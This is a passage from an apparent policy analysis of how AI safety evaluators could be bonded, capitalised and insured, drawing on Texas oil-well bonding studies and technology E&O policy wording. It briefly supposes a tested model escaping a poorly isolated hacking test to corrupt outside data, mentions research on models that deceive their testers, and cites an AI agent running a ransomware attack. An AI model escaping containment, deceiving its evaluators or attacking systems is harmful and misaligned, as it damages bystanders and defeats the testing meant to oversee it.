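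If an evaluator fails in a duty described in its surety bond, the regulator or a victim can make a claim. The surety, usually an insurance company, investigates and pays up to the amount of the bond. It can then recover the payment and its legal costs from the bonded firm, according to the insurance broker Higginbotham. Axcess Surety's *Texas Oil and Gas Blanket Bond*, a bond seller's page, puts premiums at 1% to 5% of the bond, with higher rates for companies with weak credit. At those rates, a $1 million bond would cost $10,000 to $50,000 a year. An evaluator might pay more because a surety would have no long record of evaluators' failures to use in setting the premium.

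Bonds are easiest to enforce when it is easy to check whether the bonded party did what it promised. An inspector can see whether an oil company has sealed a well, but it might take a trial to decide whether an evaluator tested a model with reasonable care. A bond for evaluators could cover narrower promises, such as keeping a hacking test off the public internet or deleting a developer's files afterwards. It could also guarantee payment of any final judgment for negligence, but the surety would then be backing the evaluator's professional judgment, which would be much harder to price.

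### Why a bond keeps the evaluator careful, and where that stops

Suppose a badly isolated test could do $1 million of damage to a bystander, and better network controls would reduce the chance of this by one percentage point. Without insurance or a bond, the controls save the evaluator an expected $10,000. A $1 million bond doesn't change this saving, because the surety pays the bystander and then collects from the evaluator. The expected saving falls to $1,000 if the evaluator has an insurance policy with a $100,000 deductible and a premium that doesn't depend on the controls.

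The bond's advantage is limited by what the evaluator owns. If the damage and the bond were both $5 million, the surety would pay the bystander in full, recover the evaluator's $2 million and lose the other $3 million, effectively acting as an insurer for that part. The bond would leave the bystander much better off, but the evaluator can't lose more than $2 million, so the controls would save it $20,000 with or without the bond.

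Sureties know this and treat a bond much like a loan. They study the applicant's accounts and may demand collateral. They often ask the owners of a small company to promise repayment from their own property as well. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors have little reason to risk their homes on its work. The surety may therefore want cash to cover most of the $3 million it could not otherwise recover, and the evaluator doesn't have that much.

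Bonds are thus most available to organizations that could pay claims themselves but would rather not lock up their money. An evaluator with $5 million can post a $1 million bond and keep its money available for other uses, while a victim can still collect on the bond if the evaluator goes bankrupt. But an evaluator like the one in the earlier example cannot use a bond to meet a requirement larger than its assets.

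A surety could also encourage care before anything goes wrong by charging more or refusing a bond if the evaluator's controls are poor. Like an insurer, it would need to be able to judge those controls.

### Capital for an organization without owners

Gilles (2006), in *The Judgment-Proof Society*, argues that most Americans are judgment-proof because the law shelters much of their income and property from claimants, not because they are poor. He is writing about individuals, but a nonprofit may also own more than a claimant can collect.

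The main reason is restricted grants. American nonprofits report net assets with donor restrictions separately from those without. A foundation might give $3 million solely for research on models that deceive their testers. Whether a hospital that won a court judgment against the nonprofit could take that money depends on state law and the wording of the grant. When a charity holds a gift in trust for a stated purpose, courts have often protected it from creditors whose claims are unrelated to that purpose. The protection is less certain when the claim arose from the work the grant was paying for, so the victim of a careless evaluation might be able to collect from a grant "for evaluations" but not from one for a fellowship program.

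A cautious regulator would count only unrestricted assets toward a minimum capital requirement, so the total net assets on an evaluator's tax return could greatly overstate its capital.

An evaluator that fell short would have few ways to make up the difference. A nonprofit can't raise money by selling shares, as a company can, because it may not distribute profits to owners. Borrowing doesn't help an evaluator pass a net-worth test, because a $1 million loan adds $1 million to its debts as well as to its assets. A loan could fund a deposit, but the evaluator would have to repay it out of future income, and many grants don't allow their money to be used for repaying loans.

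The remaining option is to save. METR's income exceeded its spending by $5.4 million in 2024, and Palisade Research's by $1.7 million, so either could have met a $1 million minimum from that year's surplus if its donors had left enough of the money unrestricted. Neither surplus would have covered a $10 million minimum. Apollo Research, now a public benefit corporation, could try to raise that much from investors. A high capital requirement would therefore give evaluators a reason to become companies and take on shareholders, who expect a return and may also own stakes in AI developers. This could weaken the independence that the profession depends on.

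Donors may also dislike funding a deposit. A foundation that gives $1 million for one pays for no tests with it, and other donors who see a large reserve may decide that the evaluator needs their help less. But if nobody wins a claim, the money is still there ten years later, and the foundation could ask for it back.

A foundation could instead keep its money invested and guarantee the evaluator's letter of credit, paying only if a claim succeeded. This would solve the collateral problem cheaply. But the foundation would bear the loss, so the evaluator would have little more reason to be careful than under an insurance policy, unless the foundation deducted the payment from later grants.

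### What happened when Texas required bonds

Texas has tried a bonding rule on thousands of small organizations. Oil and gas companies must plug, or permanently seal, wells they have finished with. A company with little money can avoid the expense by going out of business, leaving an "orphan" well that may pollute groundwater. In June 2001 Texas passed a law extending its bonding requirement to producers generally. The Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* section sets the bond at $25,000 for an operator with up to 10 wells, $50,000 for one with more than 10 but fewer than 100, and $250,000 for one with 100 or more.

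Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects from state records. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence, in a month the regulator had assigned between March 2002 and February 2003. This let Boomhower look for a jump in closures when the rule took effect, and compare the output of firms that already had bonds with that of firms not yet due to comply. The rule is better evidence about bonds than about insurance, because a surety can recover what it pays from the producer, though Boomhower describes it as an insurance requirement. The results below come from his online appendix. A lease is an area where a company has the right to produce oil or gas, and a blowout is an uncontrolled release from a well.

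| Outcome | Change after the rule |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry, year of introduction | up 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of firms | down about 5% |
| Orphan wells per lease left by departing firms | down 65% (76% among the smallest 80%) |
| Violations of water-protection and plugging rules | down 25% (33% among the smallest 80%) |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | down 69% |

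Most of the producers that left were among the smallest. In the year the requirement was introduced, 28.3% of the smallest fifth left, up from 16.5% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth barely changed, from 7.0% to 7.1%. Most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records.

Violations fell partly because the mix of drillers changed. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that the small drillers with the worst records left altogether. It also reports no meaningful change in violations by large drillers, which makes a statewide change in enforcement a less likely explanation. The evidence on blowouts is weaker. Boomhower could not reliably match many of them to companies, so he used statewide counts, and the drop shrinks to 51% when he uses Louisiana as a comparison.

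These are large effects for small bonds. Boomhower puts the damage from one orphan well at about $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater, though he warns that the figure rests on strong assumptions. A $25,000 bond for up to ten wells covers very little of that. But $25,000 was a lot for the fifth of Texas producers who took in less than $27,000 a year. It was also a lot compared with the cost of plugging and cleaning up a well. One source Boomhower uses puts the average cost of plugging a Texas well at $5,600, and another puts plugging and clean-up together at about $23,000.

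A modest bond may not affect evaluators as much as it affected Texas well operators, because a company that abandons a well can expect to lose its bond, whereas a careless evaluator loses its bond only if the carelessness leads to harm and someone proves it. If skipping $300,000 of tests raises the chance of losing a $1 million bond by one percentage point, the bond adds at most $10,000 to the evaluator's expected loss from skipping them. The Texas result applies best to duties that an inspector can check, such as deleting a developer's files, because an evaluator that neglected them would be much more likely to lose its bond. Blowouts also fell in Texas, and they are more like an evaluator's mistakes because they are accidents. But statewide counts can't separate the effect of greater care from the effect of careless firms leaving.

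When a small producer closes, another company can buy its wells, but most of an evaluator's value is in its staff, who may move to a rival or leave the field if it closes.

The House Research Organization's *HB 2020*, an analysis of a 2003 bill for Texas legislators, reports complaints that even these bonds had become too expensive for many small producers after the attacks of September 2001. The 2001 legislature had let producers with clean records pay a nonrefundable $1,000 fee if they couldn't afford bonds, but bureaucratic obstacles had kept all but a handful from doing so. A similar exemption could keep small evaluators in business, but it would provide no money for victims. Because the fee is nonrefundable, the only incentive to take care would be the need to keep a clean record.

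Required amounts also fall behind costs. A Texas operator with 99 wells can meet the blanket requirement with $50,000, or about $505 a well, while plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2025) reported nearly 8,900 orphan wells in the state, more than two decades after the bonding law.

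Raising required bond amounts is politically difficult. On federal land, the minimum bond for all of an operator's wells in one state is $500,000, and the government may ask for more from an operator with a history of violations, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). When the government gave producers more time to meet the higher federal amounts, the trade group DEPA welcomed the decision, citing the harm the higher amounts would do to small, family-owned producers. Small nonprofit evaluators could make the same complaint and would probably get more sympathy.

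### Moving the money or the risk

The small Texas producers had little money to begin with. A richer organization may respond to the threat of liability by moving its money where claimants can't reach it.

*Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye 1993) presents a theoretical model of the audit market in which the fee for an audit reflects both the information in the audit and the chance to collect from the auditor's wealth if the audit proves substandard. The chance to collect works like a guarantee. If readers had a 2% chance of collecting all of the hypothetical evaluator's $2 million, that guarantee would be worth $40,000 to them, but it would be worth nothing if the evaluator had moved the money elsewhere.

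*Incorporation and the Audit Market* (Dye, 1995) considers what happens when auditors who had faced unlimited personal liability are allowed to incorporate. Its theoretical model predicts that the wealthiest auditors will incorporate and take wealth out of their firms, while the least wealthy will earn less or leave the market. Evaluators start from a different position. Apollo Research, for example, is already a corporation, so its staff don't normally have to pay its debts, as partners in an old accounting firm did. But Dye's reasoning still applies to an evaluator's own money, which guarantees a report only while it stays in the organization that signed the report.

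An organization can also protect its assets from liability by moving dangerous work to a separate firm. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied work that exposes employees to substances that may make them ill many years later. Because the damages are large and the delay is long, a big company has both a reason and the time to hand such work to a small separate firm. They link changes in liability rules, including those of the early 1970s, to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found that companies facing such claims were more likely to outsource work than to do it themselves, and that small firms' share of the work grew. Neither result shows why any particular company did this, and small firms may have been cheaper or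 better at the work.

The obvious worry in AI testing is that a developer with billions of dollars will pay a thinly funded evaluator to run its most dangerous hacking tests. If a test escapes containment, the developer can argue that an independent contractor was responsible. Developers also have good reasons unrelated to liability to use outside testers, and most proposals for AI oversight would have them do so more often. Outside testing is more independent, but it can also leave victims with a poorer defendant to sue.

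More recent evidence from oil wells is ambiguous in the same way. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed wells in four states and found that low-revenue wells tended to be transferred to smaller companies. According to the NBER summary, non-producing wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after a transfer than wells that had not been transferred. Armitage told the podcast Resources Radio that the pattern of sales fits two explanations: small companies may be better at running old wells, or selling to them may be a cheaper way to shed clean-up costs. The researchers controlled for output, age and likely plugging costs, but sellers may know things about a well that the data don't show.

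An evaluator could similarly put its hacking tests into a subsidiary that holds exactly the required $1 million and keep everything else in the parent. The subsidiary would pass a net-worth test, but a victim could collect no more than that $1 million. Lynn LoPucki, a bankruptcy scholar whose work Gilles discusses, predicted in 1996 that large corporations would increasingly escape liability through such devices. Other scholars disputed this prediction. An evaluator has an extra reason to avoid these devices, because developers and the public might trust it less if it kept its money out of reach of the people it could harm.

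A regulator could attach the security to the work instead of the organization. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature took this approach to inactive wells. It included an option for the operator to file a bond for the full cost of plugging a well, and the bond would stay with the well for life, whoever operated it. For evaluators, the equivalent would be a bond or deposit for each dangerous test. The security would remain in place for some years, even if the evaluator closed or moved its contracts to another entity. This suits a test better than a report, because a regulator can say when a test begins and roughly what damage an escape might do.

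Another option is to change who gets paid first. If an evaluator pledges all its assets to a lender, the lender would ordinarily collect before an accident victim, so a loan could shield those assets from claims. Boomhower notes that Texas law prevents oil companies from shielding assets this way by ranking the state's claim for environmental costs ahead of secured debt. A similar rule for people injured by AI tests would cost the public nothing directly, but lenders would charge evaluators more or refuse them credit. The rule also could not recover money that an evaluator had already spent or given to a sister organization.

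Developers could also enforce a requirement if the law barred them from hiring an evaluator for dangerous work before seeing proof of its bond or deposit. Checking a certificate would give a developer far less influence over an evaluator than being liable for all the evaluator's mistakes. However, the rule would not cover evaluators that test publicly available models without a developer's involvement.

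## What a professional indemnity policy would and would not pay for

A certificate of insurance would show a developer that an evaluator had a policy, but not which losses it covered. Coverage depends on the policy's definitions, dates and exclusions, and insurers wrote most of these terms for software firms and IT consultants. In the United States, an evaluator would probably buy technology errors-and-omissions (E&O) insurance, the form of professional indemnity sold to such businesses. The policy wording used by Corvus, an American provider of technology and cyber insurance, contains most of the usual terms.

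### One claim, from report to payment

Suppose the hypothetical evaluator, with $2 million in assets, tests a model's hacking ability for a developer. It reports in March 2027 that the model gives criminals little help, and the developer releases the model. In September 2028, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. In November, the hospital's lawyers write to the evaluator demanding $8 million. Each January, the evaluator has bought a new policy with a yearly limit of $10 million and a deductible of $100,000.

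The policy covers only certain kinds of work. Corvus defines professional services as those performed "for or on behalf of others for a fee or other consideration." An evaluator paid by the developer would meet this definition, but METR, which charges AI companies nothing, might not. It could argue that the free model credits it receives are "other consideration", but that would be harder to argue for an uncommissioned report on a publicly available model. Embroker's *Technology E&O and Cyber Insurance Coverage Part* (2023) covers services connected with a technology product, including technology consulting. An insurer could dispute whether safety testing is consulting. A nonprofit could avoid both arguments by asking the insurer to list AI evaluation in the policy as an insured activity, whether or not anyone pays for it.

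The policy is also claims-made, which means it covers claims that arrive while it is in force. The hospital's letter therefore falls under the 2028 policy, not the 2027 policy that was in force when the evaluator wrote the report. The mistake must also have happened on or after a date set in the policy, called the retroactive date. If the evaluator changed insurers in January 2028 and the new insurer chose that month as the retroactive date, the March 2027 report would have no cover. XL America's *XL Eclipse Pro* (2009) already combined a claims-made rule with a retroactive date, and At-Bay's *Tech E&O Insurance Short Application* (2026) shows that technology policies still work on a claims-made basis.

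The evaluator must report the letter promptly and, under Corvus's wording, no later than 60 days after the policy expires. If the letter sits unread in a researcher's inbox until April 2029, the evaluator loses its cover.

Suppose the evaluator itself discovers in November 2027 that a software bug made its test miss many successful attacks. Corvus requires it to report this before the 2027 policy ends. If the insurer accepts the notice, it will treat the hospital's later claim as one made in 2027, so the 2027 policy will apply. If the evaluator doesn't report the problem, neither policy will pay, because no claim arrived in 2027 and the 2028 policy excludes problems that senior staff already knew could lead to a claim. Philadelphia Insurance Companies' form also excludes circumstances that an executive should have known about. The notice must identify potential claimants, which is difficult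 when the victim could be any organization with a computer network.

Legal costs reduce the money available to the hospital, because Corvus counts them toward both the deductible and the limit. Suppose the defence costs $2.5 million and the hospital wins its full $8 million. The evaluator pays the first $100,000 of the legal costs and the insurer pays the other $2.4 million, which leaves $7.6 million of the limit. The evaluator must pay the remaining $400,000 of the award.

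The limit also applies to all claims in a year combined. If an unrelated claim earlier in 2028 had cost the insurer $3 million, only $4.6 million would remain for the hospital's award. The evaluator would have $1.8 million left after paying two deductibles, so the hospital would receive at most $6.4 million and the evaluator would close. With a yearly limit of $1 million and no other claims, legal costs would use up the whole limit, and the insurer could withdraw from the defence. The evaluator would have to pay its lawyers another $1.4 million, leaving $500,000 for the hospital.

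Several claims may count as one. If the evaluator used the same faulty test in six reports, Corvus could treat all the resulting claims as a single claim made when the first one arrived. The evaluator would pay only one deductible, but all the claimants would share one year's limit.

The policy also affects whether the evaluator can defend its report in court. Suppose the hospital would accept $3 million and Corvus recommends paying it, but the evaluator refuses because it believes its work was sound. If a court then awards $8 million, Corvus pays the $3 million plus at most 70% of the remaining $5 million, for a total of at most $6.5 million. The evaluator owes at least $1.5 million, plus at least 30% of the legal costs after its refusal. With $2 million in assets, it could hardly afford that risk.

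### If the evaluator has closed

Suppose instead that the evaluator runs out of grants and dissolves at the end of September 2027. Its policy continues until December for work done before the closure. By the time the hospital's letter arrives in November 2028, the policy has expired and the evaluator has distributed its remaining money, so the hospital receives nothing from the evaluator or its insurer.

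Run-off cover, also called an extended reporting period, would insure the evaluator against later claims about earlier work. Corvus offers 12 months of it from the day of a dissolution, if the evaluator requests and pays for it within 30 days. In this case the 12 months would end in September 2028, about two months before the hospital's letter, so this claim would be uninsured even if the evaluator had bought the cover on time. The extension also covers only mistakes made during the final policy period, so it would not apply to a report from 2026.

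An evaluator that stopped work but remained a legal entity might do better. It could decline to renew its policy and buy Corvus's ordinary extension, which covers work back to the retroactive date and lasts for the period stated in the policy. One indication of the cost is a cyber policy that Cowbell issued to the town of Canton, Connecticut, which offered 12 months for an extra 75% of the premium, 24 months for 125% and 36 months for 150%. Under Corvus's terms, the last policy's limit has to cover the whole extension, however long it is.

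The law firm Browne Jacobson notes in *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* that long delays before a claim are common in this kind of insurance. But an evaluator has to pay for run-off cover when it closes, which is when it has the least money, and donors have little reason to support an organization that has stopped working. A developer or regulator that wanted cover to continue after a closure could require the evaluator to set aside money for run-off cover while it was still receiving grants.

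A change of legal form can also leave old reports uninsured. Apollo Research, for example, moved its work from a charity to a new company in 2026. Corvus's policy insures the named organization and its subsidiaries but does not list predecessors among the insured parties. Embroker's policy includes services performed by an organization whose business the customer has acquired. A new company in Apollo's position would want a similar term in its policy.

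### Exclusions that matter to evaluators

The $8 million in the example was for the hospital's own financial loss. If $3 million of it had been to compensate patients hurt when equipment failed, Corvus would not pay that part, because its policy excludes losses arising from injury, death or damage to physical property. California defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so a technology E&O policy like this one does not cover most of the harm that evaluators exist to prevent.

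Some policies partly fill the gap. Embroker pays for injury and property damage that are a "direct result" of the customer's services, if no other insurance applies and the customer has at least $1 million of general liability cover. But an insurer would have a good argument that the evaluator's report did not directly cause the patients' injuries, because the developer's decision to release the model and the criminals' decision to attack came in between.

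The gap in coverage is widest for biological risks. If an evaluator wrongly reported that a model could not help someone make a biological weapon, Corvus could refuse a resulting claim because it involved injury or a biological weapon. Corvus also excludes losses from pollutants, which it defines to include viruses and bacteria.

Cover can also depend on who the attackers are. Corvus's war exclusion applies to hostile acts that the US government attributes to a foreign state. If a federal agency blamed the hospital attack on foreign intelligence officers instead of criminals, the evaluator could lose its cover, although its mistake and the hospital's loss would be the same. Embroker also excludes war, but makes an exception for attacks on computers by people with political, religious or similar motives.

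A developer might ask an evaluator to promise compensation for any loss connected with its report. Hiscox's British policy for engineers excludes liability that exists only because of such a promise, according to the policy summary (Hiscox, 2022). Corvus also generally excludes this liability, but makes exceptions for unintentional breaches of contract and for promises to work with reasonable care. Corvus would therefore pay what the evaluator owed for negligence, but might not pay the extra amount owed under a broader promise.

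An evaluator can also lose cover by agreeing not to hold the developer liable. After paying a claim, an insurer can usually try to recover the money from anyone else who was responsible. If a developer withheld important logs, for instance, the evaluator's insurer might sue the developer. Browne Jacobson warns that British policies commonly exclude cases in which the policyholder has limited this right to recover money by contract.

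Corvus also excludes deliberate acts. If the evaluator's leaders knowingly reported results for tests that nobody ran, Corvus would pay for the defence only until a court established the dishonesty, and the evaluator would then have to repay the money. The evaluator would keep its cover if a junior researcher secretly made up results, because only senior executives' knowledge counts against the organization. The E&O part of the policy also excludes government enforcement actions, so an evaluator could not use it to defend a case like California's against OpenAI.

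### The exclusions written for AI

The terms described so far existed before most people had heard of AI evaluators. Since 2025, insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI itself, mainly because they fear large losses they cannot yet price.

The broadest AI exclusion comes from W. R. Berkley, an American insurer. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that Berkley intends it for E&O, directors' and officers', and fiduciary insurance (which covers people who manage money for others). It removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a page from the insurance agents' association Big "I", says the exclusion applies to AI use "by any person or entity."

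With that exclusion, an evaluator's E&O policy would be almost worthless. It might still cover a claim over lost paper records, but evaluators don't buy E&O insurance for that. The evaluator might argue that testing a model is different from using one, but this would not help with the hospital's claim, because the criminals used the model and the developer deployed it. If a developer cancelled a safe launch because of a mistaken warning, its claim would be for a loss in developing AI, which is excluded. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that the exclusion also applies to breaches of any duty concerning the use of AI.

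Courts in some American states refuse to enforce an exclusion that leaves a policy covering almost nothing, and an evaluator that had described its business honestly would have a sympathetic case. But it would have to bring that case against its insurer while also fighting the hospital, possibly without the insurer's help with legal bills. The result would be hard to predict. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was no leading case yet on how courts would read the AI exclusions. She expected some of the first disputes to be over E&O and directors' policies.

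Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced narrower exclusions in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, the basic business policy that pays when, for example, a visitor falls in the office. Big “I” describes three optional forms:

| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) |
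| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate policies for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a model trained on data that can create content or responses, which describes every model that frontier evaluators test. Under any of the forms, an evaluator's general liability policy would still pay for the visitor's fall. The forms do not change E&O policies, so one could still cover the hospital's claim for financial loss.

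E&O insurers often exclude injuries, including those to patients, because they expect general liability insurance to cover them. Hiscox, for example, tells American technology consultants to rely on its general liability or business owner's policy for injury and property damage. If that policy includes CG 40 47, neither it nor the E&O policy covers a physical injury caused by a generative model. Even without CG 40 47, general liability insurers often exclude mistakes in professional work.

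If a developer sued an evaluator over a report that allegedly damaged its reputation, the evaluator's general liability insurer could cite CG 40 48 and argue that the claim arose from generative AI. The evaluator might then turn to its E&O policy, since some of these policies cover libel in professional work.

### Forms on file and exclusions in force

An insurer that files an exclusion with a state regulator is asking for permission to use it, and may not use it straight away. AIG, for example, filed AI exclusions but told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" them immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

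Other insurers have moved further. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report by The Information that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers sought approval to exclude AI losses from general liability policies. State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, and some exclusions took effect as early as January 2026. The approval rate doesn't show how many policies contain the exclusions. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

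The co-founder of Testudo, a startup that sells AI liability insurance, has predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the Verisk exclusions immediately, which would bring his company customers. In April, the law firm Jones Day found that many traditional policies still covered AI losses (*“A-Eye” On Coverage*, 2026). By November, Lucas was reporting that exclusions were spreading through both general liability and E&O insurance (*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, 2026). Many policies don't mention AI, and Rosanes reports that this could lead to disputes over claims (*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, 2026).

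An evaluator therefore has to read its own policy, and reread it at every renewal. The policy in force when a claim is made applies, so a new exclusion also affects old work. If the evaluator's 2027 policy had no AI exclusion but its 2028 policy did, the insurer would not pay the hospital's claim, even though the evaluator had cover when it wrote the report. An evaluator facing such a change could refuse the renewal and buy an extended reporting period under the old terms, but it would still need a new policy for future work.

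Specialist AI insurance may not suit evaluators either. Testudo's policy covers losses from AI outputs, and a mistaken report that people write about an AI model is not an AI output. Big “I” reports that Testudo expects to sell the policy to businesses that use other companies' models, for instance in customer service. Testudo excludes developers and vendors, on the grounds that technology E&O policies already cover them.

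### Harm done during a test

Suppose the evaluator runs a hacking test for a developer, sets up the network badly, and the model escapes and corrupts a software company's data. This resembles the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, except that an outside evaluator is running the test. The software company would probably discover the damage within weeks, so retroactive dates and run-off cover would matter less than in the hospital example.

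Corvus's E&O cover should apply, because the bad network setup was a mistake in the course of a paid service and the victim does not have to be the evaluator's client. The exclusion for property damage would not apply, because the policy does not treat data as physical property. But if the evaluator had run the same test for its own research, the insurer could argue that the evaluator was not providing a service to anyone.

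Cyber insurance might help in that case. Fenwick, a law firm, distinguishes cyber policies, which can cover data breaches involving AI, from technology E&O policies, which can cover software errors. Corvus sells both kinds of cover in one policy. Its cyber cover applies when someone uses the evaluator's computers without authority, or when malicious code spreads from them. However, the wording refers to an unauthorized "person", and a model isn't obviously a person. It also defines malicious code as software intentionally designed to do damage, but doesn't specify whose intention counts when a model writes the code. If the test ran on the developer's computers, the evaluator's cyber cover might not apply at all. Embroker's wording is more helpful on one point, because it includes the misuse of a computer system to send a virus to someone else, regardless of who or what misused it.

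Cyber cover may become more important if AI exclusions spread. Big “I”'s *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* found sweeping exclusions in E&O and several other kinds of policy, but not yet in cyber policies. An evaluator whose E&O policy excludes AI might still be covered for an escaped model under a cyber policy, though not for a mistaken report.

The table shows the likely position before any AI exclusion applies. It assumes that the evaluator was testing for a client.

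| Harm during a test | Technology E&O | Cyber | General liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model corrupts an outsider's data | Probably covered | Possibly, if it attacked from the evaluator's computers | Usually not covered |
| A model wrecks a machine or injures someone | Excluded by Corvus, possibly covered by Embroker | Usually not covered | Possibly covered |
| Thieves steal a developer's model from the evaluator | Possibly covered | Probably covered | Usually not covered |

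CG 40 47 would remove any general liability cover for the wrecked machine and the injury, and Berkley's exclusion would remove nearly all the cover in the E&O column.

If a claim falls under more than one kind of liability cover in Corvus's policy, only the one with the highest limit applies, so an evaluator cannot add the limits together. If an evaluator buys E&O and cyber insurance from different companies, each insurer could insist that the other pay first, since Corvus and Embroker both say that they pay only after other available insurance. Buying both from the same insurer can reduce this risk.

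### Limits and prices

Evaluators cannot yet buy a standard policy at a standard price, but two documents from other fields give some idea of scale. The insurer HCC's *Professional Indemnity Quotation* (March 2026), prepared for a British association of lighting designers, sets a limit of £1 million for all claims, including legal costs, and an excess (deductible) of £2,500. The town of Canton paid Cowbell about $21,400 for cyber cover with $1 million limits and $25,000 deductibles.

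Neither customer resembles an evaluator, and an insurer might charge an evaluator much more. Still, $21,400 would have been about 0.3% of METR's 2024 spending, so an established evaluator could afford a $1 million policy at close to that price. It would have more trouble finding a policy that covered its work and had a large enough limit. A $1 million policy would pay at most one-eighth of the hospital's claim, and less if part of the limit went to lawyers.

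The HCC quotation also excludes work in the United States and Canada and claims brought there. That may suit lighting designers who work in Britain, but a British evaluator with the same exclusion would have no cover for testing at an American developer's offices or for a lawsuit in California. Corvus covers claims anywhere in the world.

### The insurer's defences and the victim's route to the money

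An insurer may refuse to pay even when a claim falls within the policy. The most drastic reason is a false statement in the application. Suppose the evaluator wrote that all its hacking tests ran on isolated networks, but one network had an internet connection. If the statement was important to the insurer's decision, Corvus's wording makes the whole policy void, so the insurer could refuse even the hospital's claim, which had nothing to do with that network.

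New questions about AI create more chances for such mistakes. Browne Jacobson suggests that insurers ask professional firms where they use AI and whether a person always reviews important work. If an evaluator used AI agents to read thousands of test transcripts and told its insurer that staff had checked all of the agents' findings when they had checked only a sample, the insurer might have grounds to cancel the cover after a claim.

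The evaluator must also cooperate with the insurer and must not admit liability without its consent. This can conflict with good scientific practice, which is to correct a serious error in a published report quickly so that the developer can act. A correction that only explains what went wrong in the test is not necessarily an admission of liability, but a nervous evaluator might wait for the insurer's lawyers to approve it, leaving people exposed to the danger for longer. Corvus makes an exception for public admissions about some breaches of personal data, but not for corrections to professional work. An evaluator could try to negotiate a similar exception for safety warnings before it buys the policy.

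An injured outsider has no contract with the insurer. Under Corvus's terms, the hospital cannot add the insurer to its lawsuit against the evaluator. Before it can claim under the policy, the hospital must win a final judgment after a trial or arbitration, or reach a written settlement that the insurer also signs. Even then, it can claim only for what the policy covers. If the insurer could refuse the evaluator because of late notice or a false application, it could refuse the hospital too. Some legislatures have given victims more direct rights against insurers, so the outcome would also depend on where the hospital sued.

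If the evaluator goes bankrupt while its policy is in force, Corvus must still meet its obligations under the policy, which makes insurance more useful to the hospital than a claim on the evaluator's assets. But the policy requires the evaluator to pay the deductible before Corvus pays anything. Corvus might use that requirement to delay payment if the evaluator is bankrupt, though a court could decide that the bankruptcy clause takes priority.

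The developer may compete with the hospital for money from the evaluator's policy. Clients often ask to be covered by a contractor's insurance, and Corvus allows this for liability resulting from the contractor's mistakes. If the hospital sued both companies, the developer could use the evaluator's policy to pay its own lawyers, and every dollar spent on them would reduce the limit available to the hospital.

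## Why insurers fear correlated and catastrophic losses, and how the risk could be pooled

An insurer can afford to pay one evaluator's $10 million claim because most of its other customers make no claim that year. This works best when many customers face a similar risk, their losses are largely independent, and past claims show how often losses occur and how much they cost. House fires in different towns meet these conditions well, but evaluators' mistakes don't, because evaluators are few, have almost no history of claims, and often rely on the same tools.

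Artzt and deVadoss's *Agentic AI and the law* uses a ransomware attack that the security firm Sysdig reported in July 2026 to illustrate how losses can stop being independent. According to Sysdig, an AI agent carried out the whole attack, getting in through a software flaw that already had a fix and unchanged login details. An agent could cheaply repeat such an attack on thousands of systems with the same weakness, and their owners would all make claims at about the same time.

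### Fifty policies

Suppose an insurer sells one policy to each of 50 evaluators, with a $5 million limit and a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full limit. Claims then average $100,000 a year per policy, or $5 million a year for all 50. The insurer also needs money for years that are worse than average. The standard deviation, which measures how far yearly losses typically stray from the average, gives an idea of how much.

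For n policies with limit L, yearly claim probability p and correlation ρ between any two policies, it is

L × √( n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

The correlation ρ is 0 if a claim against one evaluator doesn't change the chance of a claim against another, and 1 if all the evaluators face claims in the same years. Dividing n by the part in square brackets gives the equivalent number of independent policies. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses the same mathematics to calculate how many independent opinions a panel of AI auditors effectively provides.

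| Correlation | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation | Equivalent independent policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5m | $4.9m | 50 |
| 0.05 | $5m | $9.2m | 14.5 |
| 0.3 | $5m | $19.6m | 3.2 |

The worst case is a $250 million loss, with a claim on all 50 policies, whether or not claims are correlated. Correlation doesn't change the average loss, but it makes very bad years much more likely.

Selling more policies reduces risk much less when losses are correlated. If losses were independent, going from 50 policies to 5,000 would cut the standard deviation from about 100% of the expected loss to 10%. At a correlation of 0.3, it would fall only from about 390% to 380%.

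A correlation of 0.3 could arise if there were a 0.6% chance each year that a flaw shared by all 50 evaluators came to light and led to a claim against each of them. In years when it did not, each evaluator would have an independent 1.4% chance of a claim. The insurer would expect to pay only $3.5 million in those years, so its business would look safer than it was. Ten years of claims would have a 94% chance of showing no sign of the flaw.

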